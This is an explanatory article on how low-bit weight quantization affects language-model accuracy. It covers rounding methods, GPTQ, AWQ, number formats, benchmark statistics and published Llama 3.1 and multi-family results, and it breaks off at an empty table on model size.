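# The accuracy cost of low-bit weight quantization in language models, and how to tell it from the cost of a defence

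## How weight quantization works and how its cost is measured

Quantization shrinks a large language model by storing its weights in fewer bits. The weights are billions of numbers, learned during training, that the model multiplies its inputs by at every layer. Developers usually publish them at 16 bits each, in BF16 or FP16 format, and researchers compare smaller versions against this full-precision one. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes the model almost four times smaller, but it also changes nearly every weight slightly, so the model may answer some questions differently, and sometimes worse.

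Other changes can lower a model's scores too. A developer who ships a quantized model may also have altered its weights to block an attack, or trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The difference in scores between the released model and the original then combines the effects of both changes. Quantization loss is the drop that comes from quantizing the model and changing nothing else. Isolating it takes some knowledge of how rounding works and how much a test score can vary by chance.

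The main reason to accept some loss of accuracy is to save memory. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 fill 326 GB at 16 bits, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. Smaller models can likewise be too large for smaller machines. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) measured Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 15.0 GiB in 16 bits and 4.6 GiB in a common 4-bit format. Size also affects speed, because the processor has to read all the weights from memory for each token (a word or a piece of one) the model writes, as the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains. On Kurt's server, which ran the model without a graphics processor, the 4-bit version wrote 5.1 tokens a second and the 16-bit version 2.8.

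### Rounding a group of weights

The simplest method is round-to-nearest (RTN). The software takes a group of neighbouring weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and lays evenly spaced marks between them, like the marks on a ruler. With $b$ bits there is room for $2^b$ marks. Each weight moves to the nearest mark, and the file keeps only that mark's number. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

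$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w - z}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad z = w_{\min}$$

Here $w$ is the original weight and $q$ is the whole number stored in the file. The scale $s$ is the distance between adjacent marks, and the zero point $z$ is the value at mark 0. The file stores one $s$ and one $z$ for the whole group. When the model runs, the software converts each $q$ back into an approximate weight, $\hat{w} = s\,q + z$.

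In a group whose weights run from −0.62 to 0.88, the span is 1.50. At 8 bits there are 256 marks and 255 gaps, so the step is 1.50/255, or about 0.006. At 4 bits there are 15 gaps and the step is 0.1. The table shows one weight in this group, 0.11, at bit widths down to 2. The last row shows what happens when a single large weight of 3.88 is added to the group.

| Group | Bits | Marks | Step | 0.11 becomes | Error |
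|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 to 0.88 | 8 | 256 | 0.006 | 0.1094 | 0.0006 |
| −0.62 to 0.88 | 4 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| −0.62 to 0.88 | 3 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| −0.62 to 0.88 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| −0.62 to 3.88 | 4 | 16 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.13 |

The error is at most half a step. Kurt gives the usual approximation of its typical size, which assumes that errors are spread evenly across the step and so have a variance of $s^2/12$. Removing a bit roughly doubles the step $s$, which quadruples the variance. Going from 8 bits to 7 lowers accuracy much less than going from 3 to 2 because the variance at 8 bits is so small that it stays small even when quadrupled.

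The last row shows the effect of an outlier. The span grows from 1.50 to 4.50, and the step triples for every weight in the group, including those that have not changed. Of the sixteen marks, six now represent all the ordinary weights, the nine between 0.88 and 3.88 are unused, and one represents the outlier. The weight 0.11 is rounded to a value with the wrong sign. Jokar therefore treats the ratio of the largest value to a typical one as the quantity that governs the error.

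Smaller groups limit the damage from an outlier, because fewer weights share its scale. They also take more storage, because every group needs its own scale. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the average as $n + m/B$ bits per weight, for $n$-bit weights in groups of $B$ with an $m$-bit scale. Four-bit weights in groups of 64 take 4.25 bits each with a 16-bit scale, or 4.5 with a 32-bit scale. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) cut the overhead from 0.5 bits per weight to 0.127 by quantizing the scales as well. Two models labelled "4-bit" can therefore differ in size and accuracy even if they use the same rounding method.

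### GPTQ and AWQ

Round-to-nearest rounds each weight separately, without regard to how the model uses it. GPTQ and AWQ, the two best-known improvements, first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and use the results to decide how to round. Both are forms of post-training quantization, which starts from a finished model. The alternative, quantization-aware training, simulates the rounding during training.

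GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and tries to preserve each layer's output. If $W$ holds the layer's weights and $X$ the inputs that reach it from the calibration data, the goal is to find quantized weights $\hat{W}$ that minimize

$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert_2^2 .$$

GPTQ rounds the columns of $W$ in turn, and after each one it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Suppose two inputs to a layer are always equal. If rounding lowers the first weight by 0.03, then raising the second by 0.03 leaves the output unchanged. Real inputs are rarely related so simply, so GPTQ computes the best correction from the matrix $2XX^{\top}$, which records how strongly the inputs vary together. The last weights to be rounded have few others left to compensate for their errors, but Frantar and colleagues found that the order of rounding makes little difference in large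 layers. Using one fixed order for all rows made the method fast enough to quantize a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor.

AWQ is based on the observation that a small share of the weights matters far more than the rest. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AWQ* on OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, at 3 bits. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 10.86 at full precision and 23.54 with round-to-nearest quantization. Keeping the 1% of weight channels that receive the largest inputs at 16 bits reduced it to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights reduced it only to 22.37.

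A file that mixes 16-bit and 3-bit weights is hard for hardware to run efficiently, so AWQ protects the important channels by rescaling them. It multiplies their weights by a factor $s$ and divides the matching inputs by $s$, which leaves the product unchanged. The rounding error from these channels shrinks by a factor of about $s$, unless the enlarged weights become the largest in their group and widen the rounding step. With $s = 2$, perplexity fell to 11.92. With $s = 4$, it rose to 12.36 because the step widened in about a fifth of cases, increasing the rounding error in the other weights. The full method searches for the best factor for each channel and reaches 11.39, the same as the mixed file.

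Lin and colleagues warned that GPTQ can overfit its calibration data and lose accuracy on other material. Kurtić and colleagues disagree with them about which method is better, and attribute the disagreement partly to settings and the choice of calibration data. A result for "GPTQ at 4 bits" therefore depends on the settings and calibration data used.

### Activations and number formats

Quantization can apply to activations, the intermediate values a model computes from its input text, as well as to weights. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The software converts each weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so this format reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. In W8A8, both weights and activations are 8-bit and the chip can multiply them directly, which helps most with long prompts and many simultaneous users.

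Activations are harder to round than weights because their outliers are more extreme. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that in models with about 6.7 billion weights or more, every layer contains a few features up to 20 times larger than the others. In a model with 13 billion weights, plain 8-bit rounding of weights and activations raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. Keeping the outlier features, about 0.1% of the values, at 16 bits brought it back to 12.45. A poor score from a W8A8 model may therefore have little to do with rounding its weights.

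Number formats differ in which values they can represent. INT8 values are evenly spaced. The usual version divides the largest absolute value in the group by 127 to get the scale and needs no zero point. INT4 values are also evenly spaced, but there are at most sixteen of them.

FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format whose values are close together near zero and further apart towards the ends of its range. *SharQ* (2026) lists the positive values in the layout that current hardware uses as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The layout also includes zero and the negatives of these values. Here too, how the weights are grouped matters as much as which values are available. *MXCode* (2026) compares two standards that use these values. MXFP4 shares one scale among 32 weights and takes 4.25 bits per weight, while NVIDIA's NVFP4 shares one among 16 and takes 4.5. NVFP4's scales can take fractional values,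 whereas MXFP4's must be powers of two.

*QLoRA* introduced NF4, which is designed for trained weights that follow a bell curve around zero, as they usually do. Its sixteen values are spaced so that each should represent about the same number of weights, so they are closer together near zero, and one is exactly zero. In tests on several model families, NF4 did better than both FP4 and INT4. The bitsandbytes library offers INT8, FP4 and NF4 versions of a model. Its "INT8" version mixes 8-bit and 16-bit precision, because it keeps a few outlier columns at 16 bits (*Towards Green AI*, 2026).

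GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It can hold weights in a dozen or more schemes, so the format alone doesn't determine how the weights were rounded. In Q4_0, each block of 32 weights shares one scale. Q4_1 adds an offset, much like the zero point above. The newer "K" schemes divide super-blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups and compress the groups' scales too. A suffix of S, M or L marks the small, medium or large variant. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, but the whole file averages 4.9 because llama.cpp leaves some parts of the model at higher precision.

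### What the benchmarks ask

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge made up of four-option multiple-choice questions. They cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and many come from practice papers for real exams. The prompt contains the question, sometimes preceded by up to five solved examples, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on average. The paper reports a score of 34.5% for crowdworkers and estimates that experts would score about 90%.

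The score also depends on how the test is set up. Kurtić and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five solved examples, had it write out its answers, and recorded 68.3% at full precision. Kurt gave the same model no examples, used the default settings of a common test program, and recorded 63.5%. The 4.8-point gap between these unquantized runs is larger than most losses that studies report at 4 bits, so a quantized score is informative only when compared with a full-precision score from the same study.

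TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors. According to *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that introduced it, the benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out false statements that are common in training text. Its creators tried candidate questions on a model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without that filter. A model can score badly because it has learned human misconceptions well.

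Studies report at least three different scores from it:

- MC1 offers four or five answers of which one is true, and the model gets the point if it gives that one the highest probability. Guessing earns 20% to 25%.
- MC2 lists several true and several false answers. The score for a question is the share of the probability that falls on the true ones, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. A model that spread its probability evenly would earn the proportion of true answers in each list, so there is no single guessing score.
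- In the free-answer version the model writes a sentence or two. Other models, trained for the purpose, judge whether the answer is true and whether it is informative, or a program measures its similarity to true and false reference answers.

*No One Size Fits All* (2026) and *LoFiT* (2024) both define MC2 as that average share, and *LoFiT* traces the definition to the benchmark's original code. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) instead uses the name for the percentage of questions on which the true answers together receive more probability than the false ones. A model that puts 51% of its probability on the true answers to every question scores 51 by the first definition and 100 by the second. Scores also differ widely between the benchmark's variants. At full precision, Kurt's Llama scored 39.5 on MC1, 54.8 on MC2 and 46.3 on free answers, the last measured by word overlap with the reference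 answers.

HumanEval and MBPP test coding. HumanEval has 164 problems in which the model must complete a Python function, given its opening and a description of what it should do. MBPP has several hundred short programming tasks described in plain English. In both, the evaluator runs the generated program against a set of tests. The usual score is pass@1, the percentage of problems the model solves in a single attempt. Guessing scores practically zero, since random text does not make a working program. One wrong symbol can also make a whole function fail, whereas a model answering a multiple-choice question can lose some confidence in the right letter and still pick it.

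### Reading a loss

Most studies report recovery, the quantized score as a percentage of the full-precision score. In the tests by Kurtić and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 68.3 to 66.9 on MMLU when they quantized its weights to 4 bits:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{66.9}{68.3} = 98.0\%$$

This flatters the quantized model, because 25 of those points are available to anyone who guesses. If quantization destroyed the model completely and left it choosing letters at random, its recovery would still be 37%. Chance-corrected retention subtracts the guessing score from both figures first:

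$$\text{retention} = \frac{66.9 - 25}{68.3 - 25} = \frac{41.9}{43.3} = 96.8\%$$

So the model lost 3.2% of its score above guessing, while the plain ratio gives a loss of 2.0%. On a coding test the two measures are the same. The gap between them widens as the full-precision score approaches the guessing score, so recovery figures from easy and hard tests are hard to compare. Some public rankings already apply the correction. For example, the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard subtracts the guessing score and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 100.

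Retention is a poor measure when a model barely beats chance. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the same Llama model scored 3.7 after the correction at full precision and 5.7 in an 8-bit floating-point version. That is a retention of 154%, but it isn't evidence that rounding improved the model's grasp of science. Kurtić and colleagues therefore regard retention as unreliable on such tests and look instead at tasks where the full-precision model scores above 40.

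The GPQA result is an extreme case of a general problem. A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its creators could have asked, and with other questions of the same kind the score would have come out somewhat differently. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a proportion $p$ of correct answers on $n$ questions it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports 14,042 test questions in MMLU. The original MMLU paper gives 14,079, but the difference is too small to matter. The table uses the full-precision scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are 68.3 on MMLU, 39.5 on TruthfulQA's MC1 and 67.3 on HumanEval.

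| Test | Questions | Value of one question | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.007 points | 0.4 points | ±0.8 |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 817 | 0.12 points | 1.7 points | ±3.4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 points | 3.7 points | ±7.2 |

Kurt's test program reported nearly the same values from its own runs: 0.38 to 0.39 on MMLU, about 1.7 on MC1 and about 1.6 on MC2.

A fall of 1.4 points is therefore stronger evidence of a real loss on some tests than on others. On MMLU it is more than three times the standard error of a single score, and about two and a half times the standard error of the difference between two independent scores, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On TruthfulQA it is smaller than one standard error. On HumanEval it amounts to two or three problems out of 164.

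In Kurt's results, the smallest 3-bit version of the Llama model lost 4.2 points on MMLU, from 63.5 to 59.3, which is over ten standard errors. On TruthfulQA's MC2 the same version lost 0.7 points, less than half a standard error. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, too few to reliably detect a loss of a point or two, so the smaller drop does not establish that truthfulness survives quantization better than knowledge does. One of the 5-bit versions scored 63.7 on MMLU, slightly above full precision, but Kurt advises against reading such gains as real improvements. With thirteen quantized versions in the comparison, some should score above the full-precision model by chance.

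A study that reports no significant loss on HumanEval may therefore have missed a real loss of several points. The benchmark would need about 2,200 problems to bring the standard error down to one point. These margins overstate the uncertainty when a study compares two versions of one model, because both versions answer the same questions and the choice of questions affects their scores in much the same way. A paired comparison of their answers to each question can detect smaller changes.

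## Llama 3.1 at eight and four bits

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Kurtić and colleagues at the software company Red Hat quantized the instruction-tuned version of each size in three formats and ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the quantized models. Many users at the time doubted that quantized models could match the originals, and the paper takes its title from a social-media post expressing that doubt (Red Hat, 2024). These results apply only to Llama 3.1, which is now an old model. Other model families can lose more or less accuracy at the same bit-width.

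### The three formats

The team tested W4A16 with INT4 weights and two versions of W8A8. The INT8 version runs on older NVIDIA chips such as the A100. The FP8 version uses 8-bit floating-point numbers and needs a newer chip such as the H100.

FP8 was the easiest to produce. Round-to-nearest was good enough for the weights, and the software computed a scale for each token's activations as the model ran, so the team needed no calibration data. For INT8, they rounded the weights with GPTQ, calibrating the 8B model on random tokens. The larger models needed real text, which came from Open-Platypus, a collection of questions and answers. At 4 bits, even the 8B model needed real text.

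The 4-bit recipe also clips extreme weights. For each group of 128 weights, the software searches for the range that gives the smallest total squared error, rather than using the full range from the smallest weight to the largest. It then moves any weight outside that range to the nearest end. This puts a few extreme weights further from their true values but gives all the others a finer step.

The team chose each model's settings by their scores on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public set of tests that includes MMLU and TruthfulQA. They then checked the chosen versions on the second, harder leaderboard and on coding and chat tests. Picking the best of several versions on a noisy test favours versions that scored well by chance, so the measured losses on MMLU and TruthfulQA may be slightly too small. The 4-bit losses on HumanEval may also be too small, because the team chose GPTQ over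 AWQ partly for its coding scores.

### Scores by size and format

The TruthfulQA column gives MC2 scores and the HumanEval column pass@1.

| Size | Format | MMLU | TruthfulQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | BF16 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 67.3 |
| 8B | FP8 (W8A8) | 68.0 | 54.3 | 67.3 |
| 8B | INT8 (W8A8) | 67.8 | 54.7 | 67.1 |
| 8B | INT4 (W4A16) | 66.9 | 52.8 | 67.1 |
| 70B | BF16 | 83.8 | 60.7 | 79.7 |
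| 70B | FP8 (W8A8) | 83.8 | 60.6 | 80.0 |
| 70B | INT8 (W8A8) | 83.7 | 61.4 | 78.7 |
| 70B | INT4 (W4A16) | 83.6 | 59.8 | 80.5 |
| 405B | BF16 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 |
| 405B | FP8 (W8A8) | 87.5 | 65.3 | 87.0 |
| 405B | INT8 (W8A8) | 87.1 | 64.4 | 86.9 |
| 405B | INT4 (W4A16) | 87.2 | 65.3 | 85.1 |

Eight-bit quantization barely lowers scores on these tests. Among the six 8-bit models, the largest loss is 0.5 points on MMLU, 0.9 on TruthfulQA and 1.0 on HumanEval.

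At 4 bits the 8B model loses 1.4 points on MMLU, 1.7 on TruthfulQA and 0.2 on HumanEval. Recovery on TruthfulQA is 96.9%, and no other test on the first leaderboard falls as low at any size or in any format. But the TruthfulQA loss is only about one standard error, while the MMLU loss is more than three, so the evidence of damage is strong for MMLU and weak for TruthfulQA.

The HumanEval loss amounts to a third of one problem. With one attempt at each of the 164 problems, a model could score 67.1 or 67.7 but not 67.3, so these scores must average several attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in how the model writes each program, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. The same 4-bit model lost more on other coding tests, so the HumanEval row doesn't show that coding is unaffected at 4 bits. On HumanEval+, which checks the programs with stricter tests, it fell from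 60.7 to 59.1. On MBPP it fell from 68.1 to 65.8, a recovery of 96.6%, slightly worse than TruthfulQA's.

The larger models lose less accuracy at 4 bits. The MMLU score falls by 1.4 points for the 8B model but by only 0.2 for the 70B and 405B models, which is within the margin of error. The 405B model loses 1.7 points on HumanEval, but that is about three problems.

At 4 bits, the 8B model loses a larger share of its score on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. After correction for guessing, the model scored 30.8 on MMLU-Pro at full precision and 28.8 at 4 bits, keeping 93.6% of its score, compared with 96.8% on MMLU. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the drop is roughly four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

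Kurtić and colleagues leave this result out when they give 98% as the lowest recovery for 4-bit weights on the harder leaderboard, because they count only tests on which the full-precision model scores above 40. This rule removes some noise, such as the 83% recovery on MuSR, a small reasoning test on which the score fell from 7.6 to 6.3. But it also removes MMLU-Pro at 8B, where the loss is easy to measure.

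A quantized model can match the original's scores and still word its answers differently. The team gave the models 500 chat prompts and had them pick the most likely token at every step, so that chance played no part. On a word-overlap measure from 0 to 1, answers from the quantized 70B and 405B models scored about 0.70 against the originals' answers, and answers from the 8B models scored 0.62. The meaning changed much less, with similarity scores of 0.95 or more.

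### GPTQ against AWQ

The team chose GPTQ over AWQ for the 4-bit models because it did better on the coding and chat tests. At 8B, GPTQ scored 67.1 on HumanEval and 65.8 on MBPP, against 63.0 and 62.8 for AWQ. At 70B, it led by 1.1 points on both. AWQ led slightly on the leaderboards, by an average of 0.23 points at 8B and 0.35 at 70B.

GPTQ's 4.1-point lead on HumanEval is about seven problems, or little more than one standard error. GPTQ also leads on MBPP, and on both tests at 70B, so its advantage is probably real for these models, but it may not hold for the method in general. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models with 1 to 405 billion weights and concluded that AWQ consistently beats GPTQ. It used no benchmark that runs the generated code. The nearest equivalent was the coding category of MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out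 of ten. At 8B the GPTQ model lost 1.15 points in that category and the AWQ model gained 0.05, while at 70B GPTQ scored higher. MT-Bench has only 80 questions across eight categories, so neither difference is strong evidence.

The two studies are directly comparable on MMLU and TruthfulQA. The table gives the change from full precision for Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits. Lee and colleagues ran GPTQ with two programs, AutoGPTQ and LLM Compressor.

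| Study | Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtić and colleagues | GPTQ | −1.40 | −1.70 |
| Kurtić and colleagues | AWQ | −1.93 | −1.69 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPTQ (AutoGPTQ) | −1.25 | −0.43 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPTQ (LLM Compressor) | −2.03 | −3.58 |
| Lee and colleagues | AWQ | −1.84 | −2.16 |

In Lee and colleagues' own results for the 8B model, AWQ falls between the two GPTQ runs, so "consistently" is too strong.

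Kurtić and colleagues attribute their better GPTQ results to clipping, better calibration data and a wider choice of tests. The appendix by Lee and colleagues casts some doubt on the role of calibration data. Their AutoGPTQ run used 128 passages from WikiText-2, AutoGPTQ's default data, and lost less accuracy than their LLM Compressor run, which used 512 longer passages from Open-Platypus. Clipping looks like the better explanation, since the 4-bit settings Lee and colleagues list for LLM Compressor don't include it, but the two programs differ in other settings too.

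### The dispute over INT8 at 405B

The two teams disagree far more about the largest model. On the second leaderboard, Lee and colleagues' INT8 version of the 405B model averaged 35.6 and their FP8 version 46.4, a gap of 10.8 points. Kurtić and colleagues found a gap of 0.7 points between INT8 and FP8 on the same leaderboard.

Activation outliers make INT8 difficult. In a worked example from Red Hat (2026), the activations for one token are 1.32, 0.75, 0.91 and 153. They have to share a scale because the matrix multiplication adds their products, and separate scales could not be undone after that. The scale is 153/127, or about 1.2, so the four values round to 1, 1, 1 and 127, and the differences between the first three are lost.

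SmoothQuant, a method for avoiding this, divides the outlier channel by some factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. If the factor is 100, the last activation becomes 1.53 and all four values survive rounding well. AWQ uses the same trick in the opposite direction, to protect weights. The factor for channel $j$ depends on a setting called the smoothing strength, $\alpha$:

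$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

$X_j$ stands for the activations in the channel and $W_j$ for the weights that multiply them. If the largest weight is 1 and the largest activation 153, a strength of 0.5 gives a factor of about 12, and a strength of 0.8 gives 56. The higher strength flattens the activations more, but it creates outliers in the weights by making some of them 56 times larger. In INT8, all the weights that feed one output share a scale, so the enlarged ones widen the quantization step for the rest.

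Lee and colleagues used SmoothQuant at a strength of 0.8, followed by GPTQ, with their tools' default settings. This worked well on smaller models. The 8B model scored 68.2 on MMLU, against 68.1 at full precision, and the 70B model lost 0.4 points on the second leaderboard. They list no calibration data for the INT8 405B model.

Kurtić and colleagues started from GPTQ with a fresh activation scale for each token and no smoothing. This worked at 8B and 405B but lost accuracy at 70B, so they added SmoothQuant only at 70B. Lee and colleagues also used SmoothQuant at 405B. That is the obvious candidate to explain the two papers' different results at that size, but neither paper reports a 405B test that changes one setting at a time.

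Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's size. They suppose that SmoothQuant, whose designers had models of up to 175 billion weights in mind, misses something that matters at 405 billion. The individual test scores fit this explanation poorly. More than half of the fall in the average comes from MMLU-Pro, which went from 60.0 to 18.2. MMLU fell by 10.7 points, but competition mathematics fell by only 2.1 and TruthfulQA by 0.2. A model with generally degraded weights should have lost more at mathematics, so a fault in the quantized file or in the way certain tests ran is also possible.

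Lee and colleagues say they did not measure the unquantized Llama 3.1 405B because it would have taken more than 30 days, yet their tables include a 16-bit row for it. That row gives an MMLU score of 84.0, while FP8 and both 4-bit versions score between 85.7 and 85.9. Quantization would not raise the score by almost two points, so the 16-bit row probably comes from a different set-up, and FP8 is the safer reference for this model.

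In a table with one row per format, a bad score for an INT8 model shows only that one quantization recipe failed, and another may do better. A good score supports a conclusion about the format itself, because an INT8 model that matches the original shows that 8-bit integers can hold what the model needs.

When Lee and colleagues quantized the 70B model with LLM Compressor's GPTQ and kept activations at 16 bits, the 8-bit model averaged 36.9 on the second leaderboard and the 4-bit model 38.8. They describe this as a reversed trend in larger models. But over the same range of weights, the step between adjacent 8-bit values is a seventeenth of the 4-bit step, so rounding error can't explain the 8-bit model's lower score, and something else must have gone wrong in that run. Most of the difference comes from GPQA, where the 8-bit model scored 2.8 and the 4-bit model 14.0.

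Kurtić and colleagues' figures have the opposite limitation, because they show what specialists achieved after tuning each model separately. Someone who runs a tool with its default settings may lose more accuracy. Even after tuning, INT8 was the weakest of the three formats at 405B on both leaderboards. The two teams agree that integer activations are the hardest part of quantizing this model, but disagree about whether the accuracy loss is one point or ten.

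### Below four bits

Kurt quantized the 8B model to as few as 3 bits using llama.cpp's formats, which quantize only the weights. The table shows selected results, including scores on GSM8K, a test of multi-step school math problems. The GSM8K scores have a standard error of about 1.2 points.

| Format | File size (GiB) | MMLU | TruthfulQA (MC2) | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 15.0 | 63.5 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 7.32 |
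| Q8_0 | 7.9 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 77.5 | 7.33 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.6 | 62.4 | 54.5 | 77.4 | 7.56 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.4 | 62.1 | 53.4 | 77.3 | 7.62 |
| Q4_0 | 4.3 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 75.7 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.0 | 62.3 | 54.8 | 74.1 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.7 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 73.2 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.4 | 59.3 | 54.1 | 68.3 | 8.96 |

At 4 bits, the MMLU losses in the table range from 1.1 to 1.4 points, close to the 1.4 that Kurtić and colleagues measured with different software and a different prompt. The two larger 3-bit formats do about as well, but the smallest, Q3_K_S, does much worse. Going from 16 bits to Q3_K_M saves 11 GiB and lowers the score by 1.5 points, while going from Q3_K_M to Q3_K_S saves only another third of a GiB and lowers it by another 2.7.

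That loss varies widely by subject. Q3_K_S lost 6.5 points on the humanities questions and more than 4 on the social sciences, but only 0.4 on science and mathematics, which is within the margin of error. Kurt does not explain why the losses differ.

As the bit width shrinks, accuracy falls on GSM8K before it falls on MMLU. All three 3-bit formats lost at least 3.5 points on GSM8K, and Q3_K_S lost 9.3. The length of the answers probably matters, since one wrong step early in a calculation spoils everything after it. Dropping from Q4_K_S to Q3_K_L saves about a third of a gibibyte and loses 3.3 points on GSM8K but none on MMLU. Kurt ran no coding benchmark and tested nothing below 3 bits, although llama.cpp has a 2-bit format.

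## Five model families at the same bit-width

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is broader than the Llama 3.1 studies. It covers five families: Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, Mistral, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The researchers used one set of software to make 76 quantized versions of ten models, rounding only the weights, and tested them on eleven benchmarks.

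Five of the benchmarks test common sense, for example by asking for the most likely continuation of a short description. Two test knowledge: MMLU and TriviaQA, a trivia quiz in which the model writes its own answers. The other four, including GSM8K, test reasoning. Zhou and colleagues computed chance-corrected retention on each benchmark, averaged it within each group, and then averaged the three groups. MMLU therefore counts for a sixth of the overall average.

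The table gives their results for GPTQ, the only method they applied to all five families. Llama-3-8B is the direct predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Overall, 4 bits | Overall, 3 bits | Commonsense, 3 bits | Knowledge, 3 bits | Reasoning, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.4% | 89.1% | 96.4% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.4% | 83.3% | 91.5% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 82.3% | 90.2% | 83.4% | 73.3% |
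| Llama-2-7B | 94.3% | 81.6% | 93.8% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.6% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 57.9% | 59.8% |

At 4 bits, the five models are within 4 points of each other. At 3 bits, the best and worst are 22 points apart, and Llama-3-8B loses three times the percentage of its score that Mistral-7B does.

Commonsense accuracy falls least in every row and in all the study's other 3-bit results, whatever the method. Between knowledge and reasoning, neither consistently falls first. Commonsense accuracy may hold up partly because its tests are easier. They are all multiple-choice, while TriviaQA and GSM8K require the model to write an answer. The grouping also counts the easy questions from one school science set as commonsense and the hard ones as reasoning.

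Small differences in the table mean little. Zhou and colleagues report Qwen3-8B with 3-bit GPTQ at 83.3% in their comparison of families, which the table uses, but at 81.2% in their comparison of Qwen3 sizes. The size comparison leaves out two commonsense tests, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the knowledge and reasoning scores also differ and rest on the same six tests in both comparisons. Knowledge is 79.0% in one and 77.4% in the other, and reasoning is 79.5% and 76.5%. For Qwen3-14B, the two knowledge figures are 4 points apart. The order of Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, which are within 2 points of each other, is therefore uncertain, though Llama-3-8B's last place is not in doubt.

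### How the method changes the ranking

Zhou and colleagues also tried round-to-nearest, AWQ and SpQR on four of these models. SpQR stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision and rounds the rest. Each cell gives overall retention at 4 bits and then at 3.

| Model | RTN | AWQ | GPTQ | SpQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95.1 / 60.0 | 92.8 / 72.6 | 94.3 / 81.6 | 94.9 / 89.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.6 / 39.3 | 90.3 / 73.4 | 93.6 / 67.5 | 98.1 / 88.5 |
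| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2 / 40.0 | 86.7 / 83.9 | 96.5 / 82.3 | 97.1 / 91.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5 / 37.9 | 95.2 / 82.7 | 97.4 / 83.3 | 97.3 / 91.2 |

With 3-bit round-to-nearest, Llama-2-7B is 20 points ahead of the others and Qwen3-8B comes last. With AWQ, the two Qwen models lead by about 10 points, and Llama-2-7B drops to the bottom with Llama-3-8B. With GPTQ, only Llama-3-8B is at the bottom. With SpQR, all four models are within about 3 points of each other.

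The choice of quantization method matters more than the choice of model family. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B keeps between 39% and 88% of its score, depending on the method. That range is more than twice as wide as the largest gap between families under any one method. SpQR does better partly because it stores some weights at higher precision, and so uses more than 3 bits per weight on average.

The AWQ column warrants some caution because AWQ did worse than round-to-nearest at 4 bits on three of these four models, and on five of the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested with both. This is odd because AWQ's options include no rescaling, which is the same as round-to-nearest. Qwen2.5-7B loses only 2.8 points between 4 and 3 bits with AWQ because its 4-bit score is already the lowest in the table.

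### Model size

Zhou and colleagues quantized the Qwen3 family with GPTQ to isolate the effect of model size. At 8 bits, every size kept its full score across nine benchmarks.

| Qwen3 size | Overall, 4 bits | Overall, 3 bits | Commonsense, 3 bits | Knowledge, 3 bits | Reasoning, 3 bits | Overall, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
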